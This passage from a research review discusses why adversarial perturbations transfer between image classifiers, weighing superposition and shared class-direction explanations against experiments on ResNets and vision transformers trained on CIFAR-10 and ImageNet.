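Stevinson and colleagues next varied how much freedom each network had in arranging its features. When the evidence for different classes varied independently, networks trained from different starting weights arrived at different arrangements. When certain features tended to occur together, the networks kept those features from interfering, which left fewer arrangements to choose from. Transfer rose as the arrangements converged:

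| Relation between features in the data | Transfer between networks |
|---|---|
| Independent | 5% |
| Linked in pairs | 33% |
| Linked across all classes | 98% |

This is what the feature explanation predicts, and the experiment changed the arrangement through the data instead of merely comparing existing networks. But the jump to 98 per cent has a simple mathematical reason. In these networks, the direction that carries the evidence for a class is nearly the same as the direction from which the network reads that class. If $s_i$ is the total evidence for class *i*, the logits are approximately

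$$z_c\approx\sum_i (v_c\cdot v_i)\,s_i$$

The overlaps between directions therefore determine the logits. Two networks with the same overlaps compute almost the same function, so an input that fools one will nearly always fool the other. The experiment can't distinguish networks that share an internal arrangement from networks that merely give the same outputs.

Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, separate these possibilities. They consider two networks that give identical outputs but represent the input differently. If the first computes $w\cdot\phi(x)$, the second changes the coordinates of φ with an invertible matrix *Q* and adjusts its final weights to compensate:

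$$\tilde\phi(x)=Q^{-1}\phi(x),\qquad \tilde w=Q^{\mathsf T}w$$

Any change to the pixels has exactly the same effect on both networks, but a change made directly to the internal representation generally does not. If *Q* is a random rotation in 512 dimensions, the internal change's effect on the second network averages zero and is typically about 4 per cent as large as on the first.

One experiment used ten ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 that differed only in their random seeds. Each perturbation was computed to make a network classify 20 pictures of one class as a chosen second class. Perturbations added to the pictures worked about as well, or slightly less well, on networks not used to compute them. Perturbations added to a hidden layer worked well on the networks used to compute them but much less often on others. The first layer was a partial exception, perhaps because the networks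 had diverged less there.

This experiment used shared perturbations, so it is more relevant to this question than most. However, each perturbation was made for one pair of classes, so it was universal only in a narrow sense. The networks were also unusually similar, and the perturbation budgets were large. The smallest was 0.25 per value, or about 64 on a 0–255 scale if pixel values ran from 0 to 1.

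The proof narrows the feature explanation by showing that networks with different units and internal coordinates can still share a universal perturbation if they respond to the same pixel patterns with the same labels. Two networks with the same outputs also have the same decision boundaries, so the geometric account predicts this transfer too.

### Evidence from image classifiers

Stevinson and colleagues also trained vision transformers on real images, with a narrow layer just before the logits. They tested whether the overlaps between class directions predicted how an attack from "truck" to "car" would affect the scores for other classes, such as "horse" and "ship". On CIFAR-10, the average correlation was 0.89 when the layer had two dimensions but only 0.16 when it had ten, one for each class. The correlation also fell for a ResNet-50, from 0.80 to 0.33.

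Interference near the output therefore helps determine the form of an attack, at least in networks built to have a lot of it, but it explains much less about whether the attack succeeds. Widening the layer from two to ten dimensions reduced the average overlap between class directions from 0.61 to 0.12, but the transformer's accuracy under attack rose only from 11.5 to 13.8 per cent. If superposition causes most of the vulnerability in these networks, it must do so in earlier layers, where nobody knows the full set of features.

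Gorton and Lewis (2025) looked at those earlier layers indirectly in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*. Among toy networks that stored up to 100 features in 20 dimensions, those with more superposition were more vulnerable, and adversarial training reduced both superposition and vulnerability. For ImageNet, they used sparse autoencoders, which approximate a layer's activity with a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. The autoencoders reconstructed the activity of adversarially trained ResNet-18 networks more accurately, which Gorton and Lewis take as a sign of less superposition.

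They also found that pictures attacked with PGD activated about 351 dictionary features in the last group of layers, compared with 126 for clean pictures. This fits an attack that uses many interfering features at once, but they did not run the same comparison with random noise. They argue, without testing it, that superposition could also explain transfer.

Neither superposition paper tested a universal perturbation or measured transfer between image classifiers. The 2026 vision-transformer experiments examined the structure of image-specific attacks. The pathology study measured how well universal perturbations transfer between vision transformers but did not compare the models' features. The evidence on attack structure and the evidence on transfer come from different networks.

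Stevinson and colleagues trained networks that would allow a sharper test of whether the arrangement of class directions near the output controls transfer. They took a vision transformer pretrained on millions of other images and fine-tuned it on CIFAR-10 in repeated runs. All the runs started from the same pretrained weights, but the class directions ended up arranged differently in each. If that arrangement controls transfer, a universal perturbation from one run should work poorly on the others. If the perturbation transfers well, the features that matter must lie in the earlier layers that the runs inherited.
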